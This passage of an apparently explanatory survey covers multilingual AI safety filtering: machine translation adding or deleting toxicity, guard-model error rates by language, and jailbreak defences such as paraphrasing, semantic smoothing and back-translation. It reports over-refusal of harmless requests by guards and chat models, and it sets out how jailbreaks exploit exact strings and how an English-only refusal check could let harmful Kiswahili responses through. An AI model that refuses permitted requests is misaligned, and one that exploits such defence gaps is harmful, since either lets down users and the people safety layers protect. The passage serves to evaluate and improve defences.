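| English | 97.2% | 92.4% |
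| Hindi | 85.0% | 72.8% |
| Thai | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| German | 82.8% | 79.0% |
| Portuguese | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| Italian | 73.1% | 80.4% |
| Spanish | 70.8% | 80.6% |
| French | 70.4% | 87.2% |

Llama Guard 3 did worse than X-Guard in Hindi and Thai but much better in French and Spanish. A shortage of text can't explain X-Guard's weak results in French and Spanish, and its translation model had covered both languages from the start, so a fault in this particular translator seems more likely. An operator who knew only that French is a high-resource language would have expected X-Guard to do well in it.

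The panel that labelled the test answers also labelled X-Guard's training examples, so X-Guard had learned the panel's idea of harm, whereas Llama Guard 3 follows its own policy. Part of X-Guard's lead may therefore reflect agreement with the panel rather than better detection.

An outside test gives a less favourable picture. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Guard*, compared X-Guard with other guards on messages designed for Southeast Asian cultures, in English and in languages such as Burmese, Tamil and Thai. They report the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises how many flagged messages are really harmful as the filter catches more and more of the harm. On their collection of user-style prompts, some of the results out of 100 were:

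| Guard | English | Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|
| X-Guard | 97.0 | 86.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 97.4 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| PolyGuard 0.5B | 97.5 | 82.6 |
| LionGuard 2 | 95.8 | 78.5 |

X-Guard and Llama Guard 3 scored almost the same in English, but in the other languages X-Guard lost 11 points and Llama Guard 3 lost two. Qwen3Guard 4B, which is about the same size as X-Guard, lost only one. Two guards that read the original text lost more than X-Guard, so reading the original doesn't help if the guard handles the language poorly. Every guard scored poorly on a harder set of culturally sensitive prompts. X-Guard dropped from 42.5 in English to 35.1, and Llama Guard 3 from 55.4 to 44.1.

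Some of these direct guards also depend on machine translation. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points out that PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, whose developers claim support for 17 and 119 languages, rely substantially on machine-translated English safety data for training. The comparison is therefore partly between translating every message as it arrives and translating a set of training examples once, in advance.

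### Translated captions on hateful memes

Translation did even worse in an experiment on memes. In *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that read both images and text on memes from Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish sources. They ran the captions through Google Translate but left the images unchanged, including any words inside them. Translating the captions into English lowered every model's scores.

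One Arabic caption shows how this leads to a false positive. In a joke about a couple's argument, the speaker complains that the other person has put him off girls. The literal English translation is "You made me hate girls", which a model can easily classify as hatred of women. The speaker was exaggerating harmlessly, so a service that acted on the English version would punish him for something he didn't mean.

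Mistranslation may not explain the whole drop. Wang and colleagues report losses in every language, including German, even though native speakers rated samples of the German-to-English translations 4 out of 4. They rated the Spanish-to-English samples only 2.89. The experiment translated the captions but not the words in the images, creating a mismatch that a full translation pipeline might avoid. The German set also had only 179 memes.

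Judging the untranslated caption could also cause false positives. When the instructions were in the meme's language, GPT-4o-mini sometimes flagged harmless or sarcastic jokes because of individual slang words. English instructions raised its average score from 0.55 to 0.62 on a measure that combines misses and false positives. An operator can therefore give the model English instructions and leave the caption untranslated.

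### How much is left for translation to fix

Translating first makes most sense when direct guards handle a language badly, and some recent ones still do. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) presents a direct guard for AI answers and tests it on 1,709 conversations in each of 17 languages. Of roughly 284 harmful answers per language, the guard missed about 63 in Hindi (22.2%) and 13 in English (4.6%). Across all the languages, it wrongly flagged 1,482 harmless answers and missed 360 harmful ones. Harmless answers were five times as common, so these totals imply similar error rates of about 6% and 7%.

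Neither AUC nor the precision–recall measure counts wrongly blocked messages. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, did count false positives by language, for guards that check what an AI agent is about to do. Such an agent might read a user's email or book a hotel, and the guard approves or blocks each step. The researchers translated only the user's request and left the steps and their labels unchanged, so they could attribute changes in the guards' decisions to the language of the request, after allowing for random variation. For five of the 19 guards, the share of harmless steps blocked changed by these percentage points compared with English:

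| Guard | German | Turkish | Kiswahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | +4.7 | +4.1 | −0.8 | +5.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | +0.6 | +2.4 | +1.2 | +3.6 |
| TS-Guard | +3.6 | +2.8 | −2.2 | +1.8 |
| ShieldAgent | −7.6 | −3.8 | −5.3 | −3.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Amharic speakers would face more blocked requests with most of these guards, but Kiswahili speakers would sometimes face fewer. Smaller guards were more likely to let harm through. Nemotron Nano 9B's detection rate for harmful steps was 7.4 percentage points lower when the request was in Amharic. The effects on particular users can be much larger than these averages. When the researchers translated a request for a highly rated hotel in Paris into Turkish, TS-Guard blocked 92% of the agent's steps, up from 12%.

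Translation could do little to improve the strongest models. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same error rates in all five languages tested, and Claude Sonnet 5 showed no significant change across the three languages it was tested in. But Gemini also made the same decisions when the researchers removed the user's request, because the record of the agent's earlier steps, which stayed in English, contained everything it needed. Its results therefore don't show that it can judge a Kiswahili or Amharic message without that record.

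Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest translating requests into English as a possible remedy for guards that block too much, but they didn't test it. No one on their team read Kiswahili or Amharic, and they relied on two AI models and back-translation to check the requests in those languages. Clumsy translations could therefore have caused some of the changes they attribute to the language itself.

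## How machine translation adds, removes or alters harmful meaning

Machine translation can introduce abuse that is not in the source, called added toxicity, or remove abuse that is, called deleted toxicity. When a safety layer reads only the translation, added toxicity can get a harmless message blocked, which harms the writer, while deleted toxicity can let an insult through to its target, who often speaks the writer's language.

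Translation researchers have mostly studied toxicity that translation adds, rather than toxicity it removes. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), a Meta project covering 1,600 languages, concentrates on added toxicity because people who use translations find it more objectionable. *ReSeTOX* (2023) treats both as significant mistakes. Most measurements also cover translation from English into other languages, whereas a safety layer translates into English.

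### Word lists for 200 languages

*No Language Left Behind* (2022) presents the NLLB translator and a set of word lists for detecting abuse in 200 languages, most of which had no toxicity classifier. Professional translators built each list from an English list of profanities, insults, slurs and sexual terms, and could add about 40 local expressions with no direct English equivalent. The median list has 143 entries. The detector flags any sentence that contains at least one listed term.

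The detector flagged 71% of the toxic comments and 7% of the harmless ones in a set of human-labelled English comments. After machine translation, it flagged only 23% of the toxic comments on average, even though that average covers only languages NLLB translates fairly well. The detector's lists may be weaker in those languages, or translation may have removed the abuse.

The team then ran the detector on NLLB's translations of 1,012 sentences from Wikimedia sites. It found possible added toxicity in 0.80% of translations out of English and 0.27% of translations into English. The into-English rate amounts to 555 sentences across 201 languages, or about 2.8 per language. The test set contains three toxic items, so some of the 555 may be correct translations of those.

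Other translations are plainly wrong. NLLB turned a Wolof sentence about biological clocks into one about "a bunch of self-absorbed idiots", and a Quechua sentence about treating symptoms into "It's a pain in the ass." In a Northern Kurdish sentence about a dinosaur, it translated the word for "claw" as "penis".

These errors have two causes. The team used ALTI+, which estimates how much each output word depends on the source sentence and how much on the words already produced. The source contributed only 35% to "idiots". The rest came from the preceding English words, especially "self-absorbed", so the team calls the insult a hallucination. In the Kurdish sentence, the source contributed 68%, which suggests that the translator mistranslated a word in the source.

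Flawed training data can make such errors more likely. Translation systems learn from pairs of matching sentences, and the team found many pairs in which only one side contained abuse, usually because the other side left it out. In a trial with five languages, the team removed pairs in which one side had several more toxic items than the other. The number of toxic items fell from 33 to 22 in translations into Samoan but rose from 14 to 22 in translations into Venetian. Translations into English had four or fewer to begin with, and the counts hardly changed.

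### Sentences about people

Machine translation of encyclopedia text is unlikely to introduce insults, because the text offers few openings for them. In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) used NLLB to translate 472,991 English sentences about people, such as "I am a disabled parent", into 164 languages. None of the English sentences contained a listed toxic term, but between 0% and 5% of the translations did, depending on the language. The rate was below 1% in all but 13 languages and above 2% in six, including Luo, Yoruba and Indonesian.

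The 5% maximum is partly a result of the method, because the researchers dropped languages with higher rates after judging their word lists faulty. They also left out 27 languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Thai, because the detector couldn't separate the words reliably. The results therefore exclude some of the largest groups of speakers whose messages a safety layer might translate.

Sentences about sexual orientation became toxic in 1.5% of translations, compared with 0.7% for gender and sex and 0.4% for ability. The languages with the most added toxicity tended to be low-resource. But a language's rate did not discernibly correlate with how well NLLB translates it (r = −0.06), perhaps because one wrong word can turn an otherwise good translation into an insult. Alastruey and colleagues found that automatic quality scores often penalise such errors too little, as in their example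 of a Swedish sentence about cucumbers that became an English one about tomatoes. An operator who chooses a translator by its quality score may therefore learn little about how often it adds abuse.

Costa-jussà and colleagues also looked for causes, using ALTI+ to estimate how much the source text contributed to each translated word. The source contributed more than 40% for 45.6% of the toxic words they examined, which suggests mistranslation. The rest may be hallucinations. But the source also contributed less than 40% for about 45% of harmless words, so a low contribution is only weak evidence of hallucination. The toxicity rate was 0.60%, rather than 0.30%, when the source contributed little and the translation of a description also varied with the noun beside it. Flagging all such cases would cover 11% of translations but find only 22% of the toxic ones.

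Native speakers checked the detector's flags in several languages. All 1,827 Spanish flags were correct, but 36% of the Persian flags and 29 of the 49 Simplified Chinese flags were false alarms. The speakers confirmed 4,951 toxic translations in Kinyarwanda, about 1% of all the sentences.

### A classifier for 1,600 languages

Word lists can't detect a threat made entirely of ordinary words. Alastruey and colleagues' classifier, OmniTOX, converts a sentence into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning and are meant to be comparable across 1,600 languages. A small neural network then turns those numbers into a toxicity score. The researchers trained it on about 60,000 labelled sentences in 30 languages, with roughly 40% of the sentences in English or Spanish.

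The classifier's AUC averages 0.86 across the 30 languages tested and ranges from 0.66 to 0.97. A similar classifier trained only on English and Spanish averaged 0.82 on the same languages, so much of what it learned carries over to other languages. The researchers had no labelled test data for the other 1,570 or so languages.

To measure added toxicity, they subtracted each language's average score on harmless text and then compared each translation with its source. They applied this to harmless sentences in 207 languages, with four translators:

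| Translator | Flagged into English | Flagged out of English |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 3B | 1.10% | 0.07% |
| OMT-NLLB | 0.69% | 0.04% |
| OMT-LLaMA | 0.52% | 0.06% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.25% | 0.06% |

With the word lists, translation out of English had looked worse. With the toxicity scores, every translator has more flags when translating into English, the direction that safety layers use. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because a translation also needed a raw score above 0.20 to be flagged, and the researchers did not adjust that threshold for language. By average change in score, Gemma and OMT-LLaMA added slightly more toxicity when translating out of English. The two methods therefore do not settle which direction is worse.

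Even rates this low could matter to users. Suppose that, when the translation is good, a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and catches 75% of harmful ones, as in the earlier examples. If translation made 1.1% of harmless messages look like real abuse, the false positive rate would rise to about 1.8%. At Gemma's rate of 0.25%, it would rise to about 1.2%.

### Scores before and after translation into English

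These tests start from text that contains almost no abuse, so they can't show how much abuse translation removes. Kobellarz and Silva (2022), in *Should We Translate?*, started with 128,898 comments from two Brazilian news sites, on articles about the 2018 presidential election. They translated the comments into English with Microsoft's translator and scored both versions with Perspective API. Mild comments generally kept similar scores, but highly toxic ones often scored much lower in English. One commenter gave his street and dared another to come and talk in person. The score for that comment fell from 0.86 to 0.55, although the clumsy English version was still threatening. Because of this finding, *Ideological discrepancy between Facebook pages and shared news* (2026) scores Brazilian posts without translating them.

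A lower score doesn't prove that the translation is milder, since Perspective might score Portuguese too high. Kobellarz and Silva think this unlikely, because toxic comments written in each language received similar scores. But they compared Portuguese tweets with English Wikipedia comments, all chosen for being extreme. Other evidence suggests that the scorer is responsible for the difference. *From One to Many* checked its Portuguese translations by hand and found them correct, yet most scored higher than the English originals. *Toxic Bias* describes a bias against German based on similar evidence. German tweets scored much lower once translated into English, while the scores of Italian tweets hardly changed.

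Kobellarz and Silva also asked three volunteers which of the two scores suited the original comment better, without telling them which was which. In a random sample, the volunteers chose the Portuguese score 58% of the time. Among comments with the largest differences between the two scores, they chose it only 53% of the time, and they often disagreed with one another.

In *Investigating the Effect of Machine-Translation on Automated Classification of Toxic Comments*, Roy, Suresh and colleagues made a similar comparison with Wikipedia discussion comments in five languages. Of the 3,296 Russian comments that Perspective had rated non-toxic, 636 were rated toxic after translation into English. In Portuguese, 38.4% of comments changed from toxic to non-toxic.

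Human annotators had also labelled the comments, and their labels suggest that translation may have corrected some of Perspective's errors. In Russian, Perspective had missed 62% of the toxic comments. The published accuracy figures imply that about 750 of the 3,296 "non-toxic" comments were toxic according to the annotators, so many of the 636 may be insults that Perspective detected only in English. In Portuguese, it had flagged about 64% of the comments before translation and about 25% afterwards, while annotators had labelled about 22% as toxic, so translation may have corrected many false positives. Roy and colleagues compared the English results with Perspective's ratings of the originals, not with the human labels, so their comparison can't separate corrections from new mistakes.

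Both studies also removed much of the text that is hardest to translate. Kobellarz and Silva corrected spelling automatically and dropped about a quarter of the comments because they had fewer than ten words or too many words missing from the dictionary. Roy and colleagues kept only comments in a single language with simple punctuation.

### Slang, mixed languages and idioms

Machine translation can erase slang insults. In *Detection and Analysis of Offensive Online Content in Hausa Language*, Adam, Zandam and Inuwa-Dutse (2023) ran abusive terms in Hausa, which more than 100 million people speak, through Google Translate. It turned one vulgar insult, *yan kutumar uba*, into "father's cousins", and *wawa jaki* ("idiot, donkey") into "wow what". An English classifier would probably flag neither translation. *Dan iska*, roughly "rascal" and the most frequent abusive term in the collection,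 became "and iska". *Dan* means "and" in Indonesian and Malay, so the program may have mistaken the Hausa for one of those languages. Adam and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate failures and don't report how often such insults disappear.

Counts exist for reclaimed slurs, but only for translation out of English. Costa-jussà and colleagues used about 780 sentences for each description of a person. The word "queer", which many people use for themselves, became toxic in 374 translations into Kinyarwanda, 218 into French and 24 into Catalan. Someone who uses a reclaimed word in Kinyarwanda could face the same problem when it is translated into English, but that is an inference from these counts.

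Translation can weaken the force of code-switched text even when it preserves the meaning. In *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation*, Ge, Chua and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to translate Singlish, a Singaporean creole that mixes English with Malay, Hokkien and other languages. They gave the model hand-picked examples of translations that kept the original tone. People then rated 200 of its translations from 1 to 5. Malay averaged 4.09 and Chinese 3.83, but Tamil averaged only 2.49. Raters found that the Tamil versions often softened insults or replaced them with polite forms. Part of the gap reflects strict marking, since only two people rated the Tamil and they gave even the human-approved reference translations an average of 3.30.

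An automatic check had missed the problem with Tamil. Ge and colleagues translated 20 examples back into Singlish and measured how close the results were to the originals. Tamil scored highest of the three languages. A translation can evidently score well on this check and still sound wrong to people who speak the language. Ge and colleagues also didn't translate Singlish into English, so their study doesn't show how often an English filter would miss a Singlish insult.

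Chat models can also block the translation of harmless text. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55% of its translations and PaLM-2 for 0.12%. The sentence "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" was translated into Polish but triggered a content filter during translation into Czech. In a pipeline that translates text before classifying it, such a failure could leave the classifier with no translation of a witness's report of an explosion.

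Translating figurative language can make a harmless remark look more hostile. One Brazilian commenter wrote that a candidate had won a debate by a *goleada*, a crushing win in football. Microsoft's translator produced "gave a rout", and the toxicity score rose from 0.08 to 0.25. A score of 0.25 would rarely get a comment blocked, and Kobellarz and Silva offer the example only as an illustration.

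Dialect is even harder to assess, because automatic quality scores can fail to reflect it. Alastruey and colleagues found that systems asked to translate into Egyptian Arabic sometimes produced Modern Standard Arabic instead. Human raters marked these translations down, but the automatic scores did not reflect the error.

Dialect, spelling and idiom can combine to make a phrase hard to translate, as with the Levantine Arabic endearment *to'borni*. It literally means "may you bury me", and a grandmother might say it to a child she hopes will outlive her. People who type Arabic in Latin letters often write it as *to2borni*, with a digit for the glottal stop. A translator that doesn't recognise the spelling may leave the word unchanged, while a literal translation could produce a sentence about burial that an English classifier flags as harmful. This false positive is hypothetical. For romanised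 spelling and violent-sounding idioms, the argument that translation harms speakers still relies on examples like this one rather than measured error rates.

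## Paraphrase and back-translation as safety filters

In 2023 and 2024, researchers proposed three jailbreak defences that deliberately reword text. Paraphrasing and semantic smoothing replace the user's prompt, so a bad rewording changes the question the model answers. Back-translation keeps the prompt and uses a reworded version only to decide whether to refuse.

### Rewording the prompt once

Some jailbreaks known in 2023 depended on exact strings of characters, found by computer search, that looked like nonsense to people. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, reasoned that a paraphraser would preserve an ordinary request but fail to reproduce such a string. They adapted the idea from image recognition, where some defences redraw a picture with a generative model to remove deliberate distortions.

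The method uses a separate model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to paraphrase the prompt, with its output limited to 100 tokens (the word pieces that language models process). The protected model then receives and answers only the paraphrase. Paraphrasing adds one model call per prompt.

Paraphrasing can remove the trick from an attack, but the protected model still has to refuse the harmful request that remains. Paraphrasing cut the attacks' success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, which is also how often Vicuna complied with the same requests when they contained no trick. Another model, Alpaca, complied with 95% of the plain requests and with 88% of the attacks after paraphrasing.

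On harmless prompts, answer quality fell by about 10%, and by 15% for a third model, Guanaco. Occasionally the paraphraser answered the question instead of rewording it. Vicuna then received that answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information. Jain and colleagues suspected the loss would be larger for prompts with worked examples. They thought it most realistic to paraphrase only prompts that a detector had already marked as suspicious.

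### Ten versions and a vote

Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, replaced the single paraphrase with several rewritten copies. Their system works as follows:

1. A model rewrites the prompt ten times. It can correct the spelling, put the verbs in the past tense, substitute synonyms, translate the prompt, summarise it, paraphrase it or reformat it.
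2. The protected model answers each copy separately.
3. A judge labels each answer as a refusal or a real answer, and the majority decides whether the system refuses.
4. The system returns one response, picked at random from the majority side.

When another model acts as the judge, one question can take 30 model calls instead of one. The researchers also trained a small network to choose the type of rewrite for each prompt. After training, it tended to choose light edits, such as spelling correction, for harmless prompts and heavier ones, such as summaries, for attacks.

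They measured quality on 200 harmless prompts from AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an older model. The figures are the percentage of comparisons won:

| Prompt given to the model | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.9 | 90.4 | 92.7 |
| Spelling corrected | 81.9 | 80.1 | 89.2 |
| Paraphrased | 76.0 | 75.9 | 85.9 |
| Summarised | 63.1 | 73.7 | 83.4 |
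| Translated into French | 65.7 | 68.5 | 77.2 |
| Random mix of rewrites | 68.2 | 62.3 | 82.9 |
| Rewrites chosen by the network | 84.4 | 81.9 | 90.3 |

The vote decides only whether to answer. The answer itself still comes from a single rewritten prompt, so the vote can't repair a bad rewording. Choosing the rewrites carefully recovered most of the loss for Vicuna and GPT-3.5, but Llama 2 still lost 8.5 points.

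Rewording a prompt does the most damage when details matter. Ji and colleagues tested the earlier single-paraphrase defence and found that it lowered the AlpacaEval score by between 11% and 17%. On a test of exact instructions, such as a required format, it reduced the share of instructions each model followed by about a third. One harmless prompt asked for a film review in English and lower case. A summary of the prompt kept the lower case but dropped the request for English. A past-tense rewording began "Wrote a detailed review", which turned the request into something like a statement.

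Translation into French was among the rewrites that hurt performance most, even though the researchers had chosen French because all three models knew it well, and they had asked for every answer in English. The translation could still lose meaning. In one example, a death from "a seemingly natural cause" became a death from *une cause apparente*, "an apparent cause".

### Inferring the question from the answer

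Back-translation, in the sense used by Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, starts from the answer. Someone who disguises a harmful request controls the prompt but has less control over the reply, and a harmful reply tends to reveal what the person wanted. (Developers also use ordinary back-translation to filter translated training data.) The defence has four steps:

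1. The chat model answers the prompt. If it refuses, the system returns a standard refusal.
2. Otherwise, a second model reads only the answer and guesses the request behind it. If several requests would fit, its instructions are to give the most harmful one.
3. The system calculates how likely the chat model would be to produce the original answer in response to the guessed request. If the fit is poor, it discards the guess and returns the original answer.
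4. If the fit is good enough, the chat model responds to the guessed request. The user gets a refusal if the model refuses the guess, and the original answer if it doesn't.

An honest user who passes the check gets the same answer an undefended model would give. GPT-4 rated answers to 80 harmless prompts on a scale from 1 to 10. With the check in place, the average fell from 8.71 to 8.60 for GPT-3.5, from 7.36 to 7.26 for Llama 2 and from 6.80 to 6.34 for Vicuna.

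These losses allow a rough estimate of false refusals, because the defence leaves all other answers unchanged. If GPT-4 gives every refusal 1 point and the system newly refuses a share r of harmless prompts, then Vicuna's loss is r × (6.80 − 1) = 0.46, so r is about 8%. Without the check in step 3, Vicuna averaged 6.11, and the same calculation gives 12%. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, it gives between 1% and 2%. These figures indicate little more than the scale of the problem, because there were only 80 prompts and the ratings are somewhat random.

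Some false refusals may come from the way the system recognises a refusal. It searches anywhere in the answer for English phrases from a list that includes "I'm sorry" but also "illegal", "not appropriate" and "Hello!". A tenant who asks whether a landlord can change the locks without notice could be denied a correct answer because it contains the word "illegal".

The defence needs two extra model calls. It raised the average time per harmless prompt from 41.6 to 86.9 seconds on the researchers' hardware, compared with 45.4 seconds for paraphrasing. Stopping the second response after 20 tokens, which is usually enough to recognise a refusal, reduced the time to 49.9 seconds.

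### What later tests found

Later comparisons disagree about paraphrasing. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PandaGuard*, tested defences against jailbreaks on 49 models and called paraphrasing a "practical middle ground" between safety, cost and quality. They also found semantic smoothing effective. But some defences used up to five times as many tokens as an undefended model, and some reduced output quality by up to 25%. *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (2025) likewise found that some defences that modify the prompt caused the largest losses of usefulness for most models.

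Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, reached a much less favourable result. They had six small open models paraphrase prompts for themselves, then measured how often each model failed to refuse a harmful request and how often it fully refused an ordinary harmless one:

| Model | Harmful, not refused: original | Harmful, not refused: paraphrased | Harmless, refused: original | Harmless, refused: paraphrased |
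|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 18.1% | 24.1% | 1.6% | 5.1% |
| Gemma | 11.1% | 21.0% | 2.8% | 7.1% |
| Llama | 7.5% | 31.5% | 1.6% | 5.1% |
| Mistral | 28.0% | 31.2% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Phi | 31.5% | 30.2% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Qwen | 15.0% | 19.1% | 1.6% | 3.2% |

In four of the six models, both kinds of error increased, which points to lost separation, as with a noisy translator.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing preserves harmful intent. That would explain why the defence fails to help, but not why Llama refused far fewer harmful requests after they were paraphrased. The paraphrases may have made blunt requests sound milder. Some of the drop in refusals could also come from confused replies, since the measure doesn't separate these from compliance.

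Shen and colleagues tested jailbreaks, while Zhang and colleagues tested harmful requests stated openly. Rewording can break a jailbreak that depends on exact wording, but it can also make an open request harder to recognise as harmful. An operator who knew only the jailbreak results could therefore install a paraphraser that weakens protection against openly harmful requests.

Softer wording can also benefit honest users. When Zhang and colleagues paraphrased a second set of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, full refusals fell in three models and rose in the other three. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a study of models that read images as well as text, found that semantic smoothing with summaries lowered the refusal rate for harmless prompts from a baseline of 26% to 24%. It attributes the difference to summaries that soften borderline phrasing, and warns that the benefit depends on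 the model.

The small paraphrasers greatly reduced performance on ordinary tasks. Llama's score fell from 0.75 to 0.18 for following instructions and from 0.81 to 0.64 on school mathematics problems. On multiple-choice health questions, its accuracy fell from 0.53 to 0.12, close to guessing. A paraphrase that dropped the answer options or a number would lower scores in this way even if it read fluently.

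*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) reports that a newer variant of smoothing protects better than semantic smoothing. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026), an audit of six defences on open models, found that none of them, including semantic smoothing, gave consistent protection.

### What rewording might do to a Kiswahili prompt

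The papers that introduced these three defences tested them on English prompts. French appeared only as an intermediate translation of English questions, so the results don't show how the defence would affect French speakers. Research on jailbreak defences as a whole was slow to include other languages. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025), which covers ten languages, claims to be the first systematic multilingual evaluation of both attacks and defences. It highlights small classifiers and prompts that ask a model to verify its own answer, and the performance of these defences varied with the language and the model.

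For paraphrasing in a low-resource language, the likely effects are therefore a matter of inference. Take the Mombasa parent's question about mosquitoes. A weak paraphraser could go wrong at several points:

1. It has to write Kiswahili as well as read it. A chat model might understand the original question perfectly well but produce poor Kiswahili when asked to reword it. It might also switch to English, and the parent could then get an English answer.
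2. It has to find another word for the ambiguous *dawa* without losing *mbu* ("mosquito").
3. It has to finish within its length limit. Models often split words in low-resource languages into more tokens than English words, so a limit of 100 tokens would cut off a long Kiswahili message sooner than an English one.
4. The chat model answers whatever remains, without the original to correct it.

If the paraphrase is a question about killing in a child's room, the parent probably gets a refusal. If it is a question about which medicine is good for the child, the parent may get advice about drugs. A count of false positives or refusals would not include the second case. A translate-first pipeline that uses the translation only for classification would still have given the chat model the original question.

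The English results make such errors plausible. Small models lost much of their ability to follow instructions when they paraphrased English, the language they had the most training data for. A leading current model might reword the Kiswahili question without error, but because this step runs on every prompt, operators have a reason to choose a cheaper model.

Taking a vote would reduce some errors and worsen others. Suppose each rewrite of the parent's question has a 20% chance of triggering a refusal, independently of the others. The chance that six or more of ten rewrites do so is only 0.6%. If the rewriter handles Kiswahili so badly that each rewrite has a 70% chance, the figure rises to 85%. If it always misreads *mbu*, the rewrites aren't independent and will tend to fail together. The vote also doesn't correct changes in meaning. If 20% of the rewrites ask a different question and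 the model answers all ten, the parent still has a 20% chance of receiving an answer to the wrong question.

Back-translation would probably do more of its harm to the people the filter is meant to protect. The list of refusal phrases is in English, so if the chat model refuses the guessed request with *Samahani, siwezi kusaidia* ("Sorry, I can't help"), the system finds no match, treats the refusal as an ordinary answer and releases the original, possibly harmful, response. The check in step 3 could have the same effect. If the chat model predicts Kiswahili text poorly, even a correct guess may appear to fit the answer badly, and the system will skip the safety check. Honest speakers would then see few extra refusals but get little protection.

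An error in the guess could still harm the parent. A second model that recognises *kuua* ("to kill") in the answer but not *mbu* might infer a request about killing, especially because its instructions favour the most harmful interpretation. Wang and colleagues found that the choice of guessing model made little difference in English, but this does not show that the same is true for a language that some of those models may barely process.

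Paraphrasing only suspicious prompts, as Jain and colleagues proposed, could make the burden more unequal. Their detector measured perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly, and its stricter version flagged about 9% of harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested a perplexity filter that led to full refusals of 43% to 45% of ordinary harmless queries, so results depend heavily on the filter's settings and the prompts. A detector built on a mostly English model would probably assign higher perplexity to correct Kiswahili than to correct English. Kiswahili speakers would then have their wording replaced more often than English speakers would, and by a model that writes Kiswahili badly.

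## Guard models trained on translated examples

When developers train a guard model on examples machine-translated from English, they translate the examples once, before training. The guard then classifies users' messages in their original language, so the operator no longer pays to translate each one. Translation errors still matter, but they now affect the guard through its training data.

One bad translation among thousands of training examples hardly changes a guard, though at run time it can cause a wrong decision. Repeated errors in the training data do more damage. If a translator regularly softens a certain kind of insult, the guard is trained on mild sentences labelled as insults and on fewer real insults, so it may produce more false positives and more misses. Some gaps remain even when every translation is correct. The Basque word *uso* means "dove" but is also a homophobic insult.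 A translator probably won't render an English homophobic insult as *uso*, so a guard trained only on translations would have examples of the word only in the sense of "dove".

### From an English example to a Hindi one

Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, describe a pipeline that tries to catch errors of this kind. The team, from the chip company NVIDIA, started with an English safety dataset and produced versions in Arabic, German, Spanish, French, Hindi, Japanese, Thai and Chinese without human annotators. The pipeline has four stages:

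1. **Sorting.** A language model separates examples tied to a particular culture from general ones. A question about how to rob a house is general. A request for a joke about Jews is cultural, because it may mean little in India. GPT-4o agreed with 95% of the sorting.
2. **Adaptation.** A second model rewrites the cultural examples, still in English, with local names, places, food and festivals. For India, it turns the request into one for a joke about Sardars, a term for Sikh men. Four models then label the new text, and the pipeline keeps it only if the majority label matches the original one.
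3. **Translation.** Google Translate turns the English text into the target language.
4. **Filtering.** The pipeline translates each example back into English, and an English guard labels both the original and the returned version. If the labels differ, the pipeline discards the example. Another model then rates the translation on qualities such as accuracy and fluency, and anything below 3.5 out of 5 goes too.

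Joshi and colleagues chose the models for adaptation and translation partly because neither refuses harmful text. Such refusals are a problem when chat models translate at run time. The team used the finished dataset, which has 386,661 examples in nine languages, including English, to train a guard model with eight billion parameters.

An English-only guard built on the same base model as the guards trained on translations averaged an F1 score of 64.2 across eight multilingual tests. F1 combines precision with the share of harmful texts caught and runs from 0 to 100. Plain translated data accounted for most of the improvement, raising the average to 81.7. Cultural adaptation raised it to 82.8, and extra jailbreak examples and quality filtering brought the final guard to 84.2.

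The 1.1-point gain from cultural adaptation is also hard to interpret. About four-fifths of it came from two of the eight tests, and the test with the largest gain consists of English prompts that another team had machine-translated without cultural adaptation. Greater variety in the training data could explain an improvement there. GPT-4o gave the adaptations an average rating of 3.74 out of 5, and Joshi and colleagues found that the model doing the adaptation sometimes returned a text unchanged or altered only surface details. They also acknowledge that the pipeline may miss harms specific to one culture, because all the rewriting happens in English and follows a fixed list of harms.

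### What the label check can miss

The back-translation check needs only an English guard, so developers can use it for languages that no guard handles yet. Suppose they translate 10,000 harmful examples and 600 lose their harm. Translating back into English makes 200 of those 600 sound harmful again by chance, and removes the harm from 4% of the 9,400 good translations. The check keeps 9,024 good translations and 200 bad ones. This reduces the share of wrong labels from 6% to 2.2% but discards 376 correct translations, a loss that Joshi and colleagues acknowledge.

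In a language with a weaker translator, the back-translation filter would probably discard more examples and leave more errors in those it keeps. It can also pass text that no native speaker would write, because a word-for-word translation often translates back into perfect English. In the Singlish study by Ge and colleagues, the Tamil translations scored best on back-translation even though human raters found that they softened the insults.

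Ant Group's developers re-check each translated example under the same safety policy because translation "may weaken harmful intent or shift the safety label", as *SingGuard* (2026) explains. They discard examples whose apparent intent no longer fits the intended category. If the judge reads the translated text directly, it can detect softened wording that translating back into English might hide. But this requires a judge that handles the target language well, and reliable judges are hardest to find for low-resource languages.

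### Claimed coverage and actual examples

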